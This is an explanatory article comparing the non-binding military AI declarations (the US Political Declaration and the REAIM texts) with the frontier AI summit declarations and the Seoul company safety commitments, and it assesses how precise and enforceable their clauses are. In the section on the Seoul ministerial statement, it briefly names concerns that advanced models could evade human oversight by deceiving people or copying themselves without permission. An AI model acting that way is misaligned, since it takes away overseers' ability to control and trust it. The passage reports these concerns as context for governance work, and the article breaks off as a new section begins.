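# Military AI Declarations and Frontier AI Summit Commitments Compared

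## Two sets of voluntary agreements on AI

In February 2026, governments held two summits on artificial intelligence (AI) a fortnight apart. Each produced a non-binding declaration, and the United States and China endorsed only the second. The first summit, in A Coruña, Spain, dealt with the military use of AI. Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) that both countries declined to endorse the outcome, and neither is on the list of endorsers in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The second summit, in New Delhi, dealt with civilian AI, and both countries are on the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published below the declaration. Fortune (2026) described that declaration as the summit's main achievement and noted that it was non-binding.

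Part of the difference is how much the two texts require. The New Delhi endorsers mostly took note of voluntary platforms and playbooks. The A Coruña text, which REAIM (2026) published as *Pathways to Action*, sets out how a defence ministry should test its systems, keep records and train its people. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Several delegates also blamed strained relations between Washington and its European allies.

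The two sets of agreements come from separate lines of diplomacy, both dating from 2023. The military agreements are the outcome documents of the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began, and a text that the United States wrote, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The frontier agreements are the commitments that governments and companies made at the series of AI summits that started at Bletchley Park in England. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject.

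### Why governments started two tracks

The military agreements grew out of slow progress in an older forum. For more than a decade, states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty, and run by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a result.

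By 2019 the expert group in charge had agreed on some principles, including that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. Agreeing on rules has been harder. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, states were still arguing in 2025 over whether the description of the weapons should include the word "lethal". China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most others feared it would create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects without killing. The SIPRI researchers think this dispute reflects a disagreement about how many weapons a future agreement should cover.

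The CCW talks also leave out most of what armies do with AI. Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain that the American text covers "military AI capabilities" of every kind, including software that advises commanders, sorts intelligence or runs the payroll. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the Dutch similarly wanted REAIM to look beyond autonomous weapons, involve companies and researchers, and give the diplomacy new momentum. Neither effort needed consensus, so a government that disliked a declaration could stay out without stopping the others. But the declaration then doesn't cover the conduct of the governments that stayed out, which may be the ones that matter most.

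The frontier track began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when general-purpose models improved fast enough to alarm some of the people building them. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government convened the Bletchley summit that November. The summit's declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of particular concern (Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*).

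Because a handful of companies build frontier AI models, governments wanted commitments from those companies as well as from each other. Companies also attend the REAIM summits on military AI, but only states endorse the resulting agreements.

The frontier summits have since widened in scope. The seven headings in New Delhi included skills, energy efficiency and access to computing resources, and severe risks from the most capable models received little attention. A government's endorsement there is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on frontier AI.

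The two tracks have occasionally overlapped. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements of the revised Political Declaration on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and the Paris AI summit of February 2025 also produced a declaration on human control of AI-enabled weapons. The United Nations separates them strictly, and Bruun and colleagues point out that its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military uses.

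### Timeline, 2023 to 2027

Both series have another summit ahead. Kenya's Ministry of Defence announced in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* that Kenya will host the next REAIM meeting, the first in Africa. Harjani (2026) says one open question for the hosts is whether REAIM summits should keep producing outcome documents. On the frontier side, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists Bletchley, Seoul and Paris as the first three global AI summits, and its *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes the Geneva summit as the fifth, after New Delhi.

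Two events of autumn 2026 fall outside the summit series but concern the same models. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries appealed for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France did not sign the appeal. Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting in Paris that ended in a declaration, published in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it.

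| Date | Track | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 February 2023 | Military | The United States unveils the Political Declaration at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, which also yields a Call to Action | Steene and Jenks; REAIM |
| 1 November 2023 | Military | The United States announces the first endorsements of the revised Political Declaration | Steene and Jenks |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Frontier | First AI summit, Bletchley Park: Bletchley Declaration | Bruun and colleagues |
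| May 2024 | Frontier | Second AI summit, Seoul: companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Élysée |
| September 2024 | Military | Second REAIM summit, Seoul: Blueprint for Action | Bruun and colleagues; REAIM |
| February 2025 | Frontier | Third AI summit, Paris | Bruun and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Military | An expert commission set up through REAIM publishes its report; the hosts have put off the third summit until February | Bruun and colleagues |
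| 5 February 2026 | Military | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña: Pathways to Action | Dawn |
| 19 February 2026 | Frontier | Fourth AI summit, New Delhi: New Delhi declaration | India's Ministry of External Affairs |
| 21 September 2026 | Frontier | Leaders from more than twenty countries appeal for human supervision of advanced AI | Le Monde Informatique |
| 9 November 2026 | Frontier | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Élysée |
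| 7–8 April 2027 | Military | Fourth REAIM summit, Nairobi (planned) | Kenya's Ministry of Defence |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Frontier | Fifth AI summit, Geneva (planned) | Swiss Federal Office of Communications |

### Soft law and its neighbours

The commitments in this timeline are soft law, meaning written commitments that states or companies accept publicly but that do not bind them legally. A government that breaks one may lose goodwill, but no other government can claim a breach of international law on that ground alone. Soft law appeals to governments because they can usually endorse it without ratifying anything or changing a statute.

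The REAIM and American documents are non-binding, but both call for compliance with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. That duty comes from treaties and custom, so it binds states that declined to endorse in A Coruña as much as those that endorsed. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that the Political Declaration neither adds to nor alters its endorsers' legal obligations.

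A treaty is an agreement between states under international law, and it binds each state that consents to it, usually by ratifying it. The CCW is a treaty, and a new protocol to it on autonomous weapons would also be a treaty, binding the states that joined it. A party that violates a treaty commits a legal wrong against the other parties, even if no court can hear the case.

UN General Assembly resolutions go to a vote of all member states, whereas voluntary agreements cover only those who choose to join. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5, with the United States voting against. Such a resolution only recommends conduct to states, and many lawyers also class it as soft law. But the majority can use it to start a UN process even if other states object. Resolution 80/58 provided for three days of talks in Geneva, which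 took place in June 2026. Just Security reported that the United States did not attend.

Company pledges are further from international law, since companies do not make treaties with states as states do with each other. A company that joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments can change or drop its pledge on its own unless a statute or contract binds it. Natorski argues that states keep the decisive role in negotiating and implementing soft law on AI even when companies and civil society take part. This fits the military track better than the frontier track, where companies own the models and must carry out much of what governments want.

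### Obligation, precision and delegation

All of these agreements are non-binding, so sorting them by whether they are binding is little help. *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), by the political scientists and lawyers Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane, Andrew Moravcsik, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Duncan Snidal, offers a finer scale by dividing an agreement's legal character into three dimensions.

Obligation is how far a commitment legally binds those who make it. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The three can vary independently. A treaty may be fully binding but so vague that nobody can tell who has broken it, while a voluntary technical standard may be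 very precise.

A clause from the New Delhi declaration illustrates low obligation. Its endorsers "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI "as a voluntary and non-binding framework". The words "voluntary and non-binding" exclude a legal duty, and "take note of" is weak even as a political commitment, since a government can take note of a charter and do nothing about it. In the American Political Declaration, the endorsing states "will" implement the listed measures. Neither text is legally binding, but a government would find it harder to justify ignoring the American one.

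Paragraph D of the Political Declaration is imprecise. It says states "should take proactive steps to minimize unintended bias in military AI capabilities", but does not define those steps or an acceptable level of bias. Steene and Jenks reasonably defend the word "minimize" on the ground that nobody can eliminate such bias completely. Still, two armies could act very differently and both claim to have complied.

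Paragraph F involves no delegation. It says states should develop their systems with methods and data that are "auditable by their relevant defense personnel". These auditors belong to the same defence establishment as the developers, and the commentary by Steene and Jenks makes clear that the clause gives no one outside that establishment a right to inspect the methods or data.

A comparison of the military and frontier tracks has to cover all three dimensions, because a text can improve on one without improving on the others. For instance, more detailed promises do not give outsiders any more power to check whether they are kept.

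### Endorsement, follow-up, accountability and hardening

An endorsement is a public statement by a state or company that it supports a text, and it creates no legal duty. Taking part in a meeting or voting for a related UN resolution does not count as an endorsement. Stanciuc reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the Paris Call discussions, but the United States did not sign. China voted for UN resolution 80/58 two months before it declined to endorse the text in A Coruña. Governments can add their names after a summit ends, so any count of endorsers needs a date.

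A follow-up mechanism is a meeting, working group, report or institution meant to carry a commitment forward after its announcement. Examples include the regular dialogue among endorsing states that the United States planned from early 2024 and the expert commission that the 2023 REAIM summit asked for a report. A promise to continue discussions counts only once someone convenes them. A mechanism can also lapse while the text of the commitment remains in place. Just Security reported in 2026 that the United States had suspended its work on the Political Declaration.

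Accountability is the most demanding of these terms. It means that an actor must report on its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Endorsers of the Political Declaration promised some transparency by undertaking to "release appropriate information" about how they implement it. No outside body is responsible for judging that information, so this falls short of accountability.

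The REAIM documents use "accountable" in another sense. The drafters in A Coruña wrote that states and individuals should "remain accountable", meaning that people, not machines, bear legal and ethical responsibility for military decisions. A court martial can hold an officer fully accountable, but it does not make the state answer to other states for the promise it made them.

Hardening occurs when a voluntary commitment becomes a legally binding rule through a treaty, statute, regulation or contract. A later declaration with firmer language does not count, because it is still soft law. Lawmakers may have had the same idea before the commitment was made, so a binding law on the same subject counts only if they took its content from the commitment. A commitment can also harden for some parties and stay voluntary for everyone else, as when a statute binds people and companies within one country's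 jurisdiction or a procurement contract binds one supplier.

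## What the military texts ask of states

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers all military uses of AI, from selecting targets to deciding promotions. In the revised version of November 2023, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes, the definition of AI includes any machine performing tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, even tasks that "remain purely in the digital realm".

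The REAIM texts are just as broad. The 2024 Blueprint for Action, which Digital Watch (2024) reproduces in *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, lists decision support in combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations alongside weapons as uses that may deserve particular attention. Some of the vagueness in these texts comes from using the same few sentences to cover both a missile battery and a payroll program.

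### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The November text lists ten measures, lettered A to J, that states "should" carry out, followed by six pledges about what endorsing states "will" do. Paragraph A states generally that armed forces should adopt and implement the principles.

**Law.** Under paragraph B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", so that their forces use AI consistently with international law. A legal review examines whether a new weapon or method of fighting would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires states that have joined it to review new weapons, but the declaration's "such as" makes a review one option among several. Steene and Jenks say that training in the law of armed conflict or a system for reporting violations would also count. RSIS's *The REAIM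 "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a Singapore research school, points out that few countries have the capacity to carry out reviews and that AI is not a countable object like a missile, which makes it harder to say what the lawyers should assess.

**Senior oversight.** Paragraph C calls on senior officials to oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as an example. With some exceptions, the directive requires a senior-level review before formal development starts and another before fielding. Paragraph C does not specify the stage at which oversight must happen or the rank of the officials. It also does not cover the use of systems already in service, which other paragraphs address.

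**Care and training.** Relevant personnel should exercise "appropriate care" (paragraph E), and anyone who uses a system or approves its use should have enough training to understand its limits (paragraph G). The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without thinking. For decision-support software this may be the most important of the ten measures, because an officer who approves every suggestion has formal control but adds no judgment of their own.

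**Bias and audit.** Under paragraph D, states should minimize unintended bias. The drafters took this from a Pentagon ethical principle, and NATO has a very similar one. The drafters kept the word "unintended" because armed forces want some biases. For example, Steene and Jenks describe promotion software that deliberately favours air defence officers or people with language skills. Under paragraph F, states should use development methods and data that defence personnel can audit.

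**Defined uses and testing.** Paragraph H calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for engineering that fits them. Paragraph I calls for "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" within those uses throughout the system's life. Testing depends on defined uses because testers need to know what a system is for. If a system keeps learning after delivery, the state should also make sure that its critical safety features have not degraded.

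**Safeguards.** Under paragraph J, states should have appropriate safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond, "for example by disengaging or deactivating deployed systems". A safeguard does not have to involve a person. Steene and Jenks cite space rockets that monitor themselves and self-destruct automatically, which is much faster than relying on a human controller.

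The six pledges are firmer in tone. Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public, release appropriate information about implementation, support other efforts, keep talking to each other, and promote the measures elsewhere.

Little of this was new for the United States. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the text to five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and to NATO's similar list. In written answers to a defence news site, the US State Department said that the country had already committed to fulfilling all of the practices (*State Department response to Breaking Defense*, 2023). The United States was in effect asking other governments to adopt its existing policy. The ten measures would require a good deal of work from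 a force with no AI policy.

### What changed between February and November 2023

The first version contained twelve statements, which Inside Unmanned Systems, a trade magazine, printed in *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. Kahn (2024), in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use of AI*, describes the revision as a consolidation of twelve principles into ten, with some additions and removals. The clause on defined uses stayed the same. The main differences elsewhere are these:

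| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over actions critical to decisions on their use | No provision |
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" principles | Military organizations "adopt and implement these principles" |
| Law | "Effective steps" so that forces "only" use AI lawfully | "Appropriate steps"; no "only"; states also consider using AI to protect civilians |
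| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence capabilities | No "all"; officials oversee "effectively and appropriately" |
| Care | Includes "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No mention of human judgment in this clause |
| Bias | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Audit | Auditable methods, data and documentation | The same, but "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
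| Training | Enough understanding for context-informed judgments | Adds automation bias |
| Systems that keep learning | "A monitoring process" | "Processes such as monitoring" |
| Safeguards | States build in the ability to deactivate a system | Deactivation is an example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Exports | A subject for further discussions | No provision |

The opening paragraph of the US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) changed between the February and November versions. The February version referred to the duty to comply with humanitarian law in armed conflict. The November version refers to the duty to comply with applicable international law in all military use of AI, in peace or war.

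*The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) attributes most of the edits to haggling over single words and describes all of them, except the nuclear deletion, as either improvements or very minor. Some were improvements. Automation bias is a real problem that the first draft missed, and the pledge to release information partly makes up for the loss of "publish". But Depp is too generous about the rest. In the February text, states were to build an off switch into their systems, while the November text mentions one only as an example. The new audit clause, which Depp calls sturdier, adds transparency but also specifies who the auditors are, which the earlier wording left open.

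The drafters moved the promise of continued discussions from the list of measures to the closing pledges, although Depp also writes that the revision abandoned it. They did drop the sentence about applying these practices to arms exports.

### The provision on nuclear weapons

In February 2023 the State Department proposed that states keep "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis on which a leader would base it. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* treated the clause as a central proposal of the declaration. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already made the same commitment in a joint working paper in 2022, according to SIPRI's *Advancing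 governance at the nexus* (2025).

By November the clause was gone. Depp says it was removed because many signatories did not want to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. On this account, the resistance came from countries without nuclear weapons, which feared that a rule on how to use them would imply that their use could be acceptable. Depp does not name the countries. Steene and Jenks, who go through the revised text paragraph by paragraph, do not mention the deletion.

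The clause returned in September 2024 in paragraph 5 of the Blueprint for Action, which repeats it almost word for word and adds "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". That addition addresses the objection Depp describes. But according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, the nuclear language was the main reason China, a nuclear power, did not support the Blueprint.

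Two months later, the American and Chinese presidents jointly affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement is narrower than the Blueprint because it covers the decision but not everything that informs it. This may be why China could agree to it, though no official explanation confirms that. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* notes that the two leaders did not define how their commitment should work in practice.

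The 2026 Pathways to Action has no nuclear provision, although the expert commission that the Netherlands set up after the first summit had recommended a legally binding agreement on the subject. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. As evidence, it cites a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear risks that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on. That can't be the full explanation, because three of those states had volunteered the same commitment in 2022. They may have objected to a UN process on their arsenals more than to the principle.

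### What each REAIM text added

The Government of the Netherlands (2023) published the *REAIM Call to Action* after the summit in The Hague. The first sixteen of its 25 points are mostly observations about AI and its risks. In the other nine, the endorsers mostly welcome, invite or encourage action, such as states developing national strategies, researchers studying how people and machines work together, and companies sharing good practices. They come closest to a promise in point 6, where they say they "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions". Kahn fairly concludes that the document mainly urges its signatories to acknowledge the importance of the subject.

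It does contain a few frank passages. In point 8, the endorsers recognize that adopting AI too slowly may put a force at a disadvantage, while adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm. Point 12, on human oversight, refers to "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", which matter because a supervisor with only a few seconds to decide may not be able to exercise much oversight.

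The Blueprint for Action of 2024 is closer to a set of principles. Lee reported for Reuters, in *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, that its guidelines were more practical than those of the year before. Besides the nuclear clause, it states that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". Its endorsers encourage effective legal review procedures and stress the need to keep AI from helping anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. They also stress that work on responsible AI should not hamper military research and innovation.

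The Blueprint was less specific than the earlier Call to Action on data governance, which RSIS picks out as one of the Blueprint's three most promising subjects. Endorsers of the Call to Action affirmed that states should collect, share and delete data in line with international law, while endorsers of the Blueprint acknowledged a need for further discussions. On human control, the Blueprint refers to "appropriate human involvement", including measures related to judgement and control over the use of force, and each state can decide how much involvement is appropriate. The Blueprint does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later used to summarize it.

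By 2026 the organizers wanted a document about implementation, because the Blueprint had offered little guidance on how to carry it out. Much of the Pathways to Action reads like instructions to a defence ministry. REAIM covers these subjects, among others:

- **Human responsibility.** States and individuals remain accountable for what they do and for what they fail to do, from the first plans for a system to its retirement. Decision-support software should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the operator's training and fatigue.
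- **Chains of command.** States should encourage clear chains of command so that individuals are responsible for operations that involve AI. They should consider tools for establishing afterwards what happened, such as digital forensics and after-action reviews.
- **Risk assessment.** States should consider assessing legal, humanitarian and operational risks before deployment, and update the assessments as systems and threats change.
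- **Testing.** Ministries should write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement, and tie each system to the uses for which they have tested it.
- **Information sharing.** States should share appropriate information on national policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review "where consistent with national security".

Other paragraphs suggest that each country name a responsible AI officer, and that governments consider crisis communication arrangements in case an AI system causes an unintended escalation. The verbs vary in strength, with states asked to "conduct" legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons and "maintain" audit trails, but only to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. The weaker wording on chains of command is odd, since armies had them long before AI.

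### Three clauses and what would breach them

One way to measure a clause's precision is to ask what evidence an observer would need to conclude that a state had broken it.

An army that fielded a patrol drone its operators could not switch off after launch would clearly fail to follow the February 2023 wording of the Political Declaration's paragraph J, which covers safeguards. An engineer could confirm this by examining the drone. Under the November wording, the army could reply that the drone's short battery life and fixed operating area are "appropriate safeguards". Steene and Jenks sensibly say that safeguards should match the seriousness of a possible failure. However, the declaration has no scale for this and each army judges its own case, so only a system with no safeguards at all would plainly fall short.

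Paragraph 18 of the Pathways to Action is more precise than the Political Declaration. It calls on states to "maintain audit trails and documentation across the life cycle, including mechanisms for incident reporting", without the qualifier "appropriate". If a ministry keeps no records of how it developed a targeting system, or its soldiers have no channel for reporting malfunctions, it has not done what the paragraph describes. But the sentence introducing the list weakens the commitment, because in it the endorsers "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to take these steps. Endorsing governments are therefore among those invited to keep records. The Political Declaration makes a stronger commitment, since its endorsers wrote that they "will implement" the measures.

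No observable act would breach paragraph 23(a) of the Pathways, the clause on sharing information. The information must be "appropriate", and the sharing must be consistent with national security. The introduction to paragraph 23 adds that states take such measures "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate". A government that shared nothing for ten years could rely on any one of these phrases. A promise to publish the national procedure for legal reviews within a year would have been easy to check and need not have exposed secrets about particular weapons.

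The same looseness makes it hard to say when a government has changed course. In January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy that, according to Just Security, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits constraints on the technology to "any lawful use". The strategy clearly departs from the attitude of 2023, but it is much harder to name a measure in the Political Declaration that it violates, because the Pentagon could drop the language of responsible AI and still maintain that its testing and safeguards are appropriate.

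### The case for general wording

Steene and Jenks defend most of the drafters' qualifiers one by one. "Applicable" international law varies because states have joined different treaties. "Relevant" personnel are the people who work on a given system, and they differ between systems. Testing should be "appropriate" because some system failures may kill people while others may only delay a payment. Small and large armies can both follow a text like this using their existing procedures.

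General wording also attracts support. No other state had publicly endorsed the February text when the revision came out, and dozens endorsed the revision. How much the softer language contributed is uncertain, since American diplomats also had nine months to canvass other governments. The 2026 summit is consistent with the drafters' view, because its more concrete text drew fewer endorsements, though the quarrel between Washington and its allies also affected that result. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the underlying problem to Reuters, in comments that Dawn carried, as a "prisoner's dilemma". Governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead. Qualifiers let them endorse a limit while keeping most of their freedom to act.

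These arguments justify some flexibility, but not as much as the texts allow. If testing should depend on risk, the drafters could have named a few high-risk categories and set a minimum standard for each. The Pentagon's directive does something similar by requiring two senior reviews for most autonomous weapons. Under such a rule, a force can still decide who conducts the reviews and what evidence the panel needs, and an auditor can check whether the reviews took place. Fewer states might have endorsed a stricter rule. The drafters chose breadth, which is defensible for a first agreement, but a long list of endorsers is therefore poor evidence that armies have changed their behavior.

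### General-purpose models

None of the four texts sets rules specifically for general-purpose AI models. The Political Declaration defines AI broadly enough to cover their use by armed forces, but two of its measures fit them badly. Paragraph H is written for military systems that engineers design for explicit, well-defined uses, whereas companies build general-purpose models for a wide range of tasks. A ministry can define a narrow use for a model, such as summarizing intelligence reports, and test it for that, but the model will still have many other abilities that the ministry has not tested.

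Under paragraph F of the declaration, defence personnel should be able to audit the data sources and design procedures behind a system. When the system is a commercial model, the company holds that information, and the declaration does not explain how a ministry should obtain it. The Call to Action recognises that AI development takes place mainly in the civil sector, and it encourages companies to share good practices, subject to "restrictions on commercial proprietary information".

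The Pathways to Action comes closest to the subject. Paragraph 11 warns that fast advances, "including Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) or even Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)", may outpace the methods for checking that systems are reliable. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and ASI means AI that far surpasses them. The programme for the A Coruña summit, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Summit 2026* (2026), lists a first plenary session on AGI, AI agents and human control. The endorsers responded by supporting research on robustness and on interpretability, the study of how models arrive at their outputs. They did not name a level of capability at which an armed force should stop using a model, or ask companies to test their models for dangerous abilities before supplying them to armed forces.

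## What the frontier AI texts ask of governments and companies

Governments have asked much more of AI companies than of themselves. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised to test their models for dangerous abilities before release. No military text asks companies to do this. Governments also adopted their own declarations at the summit, which people often confuse with the company pledges. In a declaration, governments describe a problem and how they will work on it together, whereas in a company pledge, developers describe how they will treat their own models, and governments act mostly as hosts and witnesses.

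### Government declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 mostly describes the risks of frontier AI and their causes. Its endorsers attributed the risks to "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That is, a person might use a powerful model to do harm, or the model might act against its makers' wishes. The governments assigned developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies for them, which could differ from country to country. None of them undertook to license a model, test one or pass a law, so a government could meet its commitments by attending meetings and funding some research.

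At the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a Ministerial Statement the next day, according to *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). The leaders treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals, so the summits had begun to broaden before the Paris meeting. The ministers called it imperative to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", from current models as well as frontier ones, in the text published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

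The ministers' most concrete plan was to develop shared thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without precautions. The British government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the first agreement of its kind. The ministers had in mind models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Outsiders could have checked this plan more easily than anything else in the government declarations, because they only had to see whether governments produced common thresholds. The Paris statement, issued nine months later, contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan.

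The Prime Minister of Canada published that statement, which lists six priorities. The first is wider access to AI, and safety appears in the second, which says AI should be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The word "risks" appears once, in a sentence about information integrity. The practical measures are a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. On severe risks from frontier models, the signatories commended the two earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments launched there.

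The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 goes further in the same direction. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), a commentary by summit participants, quotes the declaration's claim that "wide-scale adoption" of AI has unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development.

| Text | Main concern in the wording | What governments undertake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Shared research on the risks; national policies based on risk |
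| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Support for AI safety institutes and cooperation between them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | "The full spectrum of AI risks", including severe ones | Work on shared thresholds |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Digital divides, market concentration, jobs and energy | A public-interest AI platform; observatories on energy and jobs |
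| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Adoption of AI for development | Taking note of voluntary platforms and a charter on access |

Every row includes some language about safety, but the reason for it changes. At Bletchley, governments wanted safety to prevent a disaster. In New Delhi, they called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", which makes safety a condition for getting people to use the technology. A government could accept the New Delhi sentence even if it didn't believe catastrophic risk was real.

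A commentary published by eTrade for all described Paris as the end of the "Bletchley AI safety narrative", but added that the Paris text gave more weight to short-term risks, including jobs and consumer protection. Brookings likewise found that diffusion and development had replaced safety as the organizing idea, and attributed this partly to a change in who was taking part. Most countries have no frontier developer, and their governments worry at least as much about being excluded from AI as about losing control of it. The worry about exclusion is sensible, and the 2025 and 2026 declarations address it better than Bletchley did.

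The wording of the declarations somewhat overstates the change. Technical work on safety continued alongside the summits, including an international scientific report that its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, presented in New Delhi. The trend has also since partly reversed. The French government hosted the summit whose statement used the word "risks" once. In November 2026 it hosted another meeting, at which the signatories wrote of "loss of control".

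### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments step by step

The companies' text from Seoul, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), consists of an opening promise and eight paragraphs under three outcomes. Companies are to manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be appropriately open about it. In the opening, they promise to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France, but the drafters did not define "severe." A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, which levels of risk it will not accept, and what it does when a model reaches them.

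The first outcome takes up five of the eight paragraphs. As an example, suppose a company is training a model that may turn out to be very good at biology.

1. The company assesses the risks before it deploys the model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It looks at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the company's precautions work.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. One might be that the model gives a novice enough help to make a dangerous virus. The company should explain how it chose the thresholds, and it monitors how close the model is to them.
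3. It explains which precautions would keep the risk below the thresholds. It might train the model to refuse certain requests, or protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft.
4. It decides in advance what to do if the model reaches a threshold. It carries on only if it assesses that the risk remaining after precautions is below the threshold. If no precautions can achieve that, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.
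5. It keeps investing in its ability to do all of this.

Step four depends entirely on step two, because a company that hasn't set thresholds has no point at which it would have to stop.

The second outcome is a single paragraph on accountability within companies. Companies agree to develop internal governance, assign roles and provide enough resources. Employees may answer to their managers under this arrangement, but the company does not answer to anyone outside it for the result.

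The third outcome has two paragraphs, both on openness. Companies will publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should share the more sensitive details with trusted parties, such as the government of the country where they are headquartered. They will also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company that reports no outside involvement would still keep this commitment.

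The companies also affirm a list of good practices that appears before the eight paragraphs. It includes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), protecting unreleased weights, labelling AI-generated sound and images, and reporting publicly what models can and cannot do. The list is one sentence long and sets no thresholds or dates.

### What would breach the company promises

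A reader can identify weak clauses in these texts, as in the military ones, by asking what an observer would have to see to conclude that a company had broken its word.

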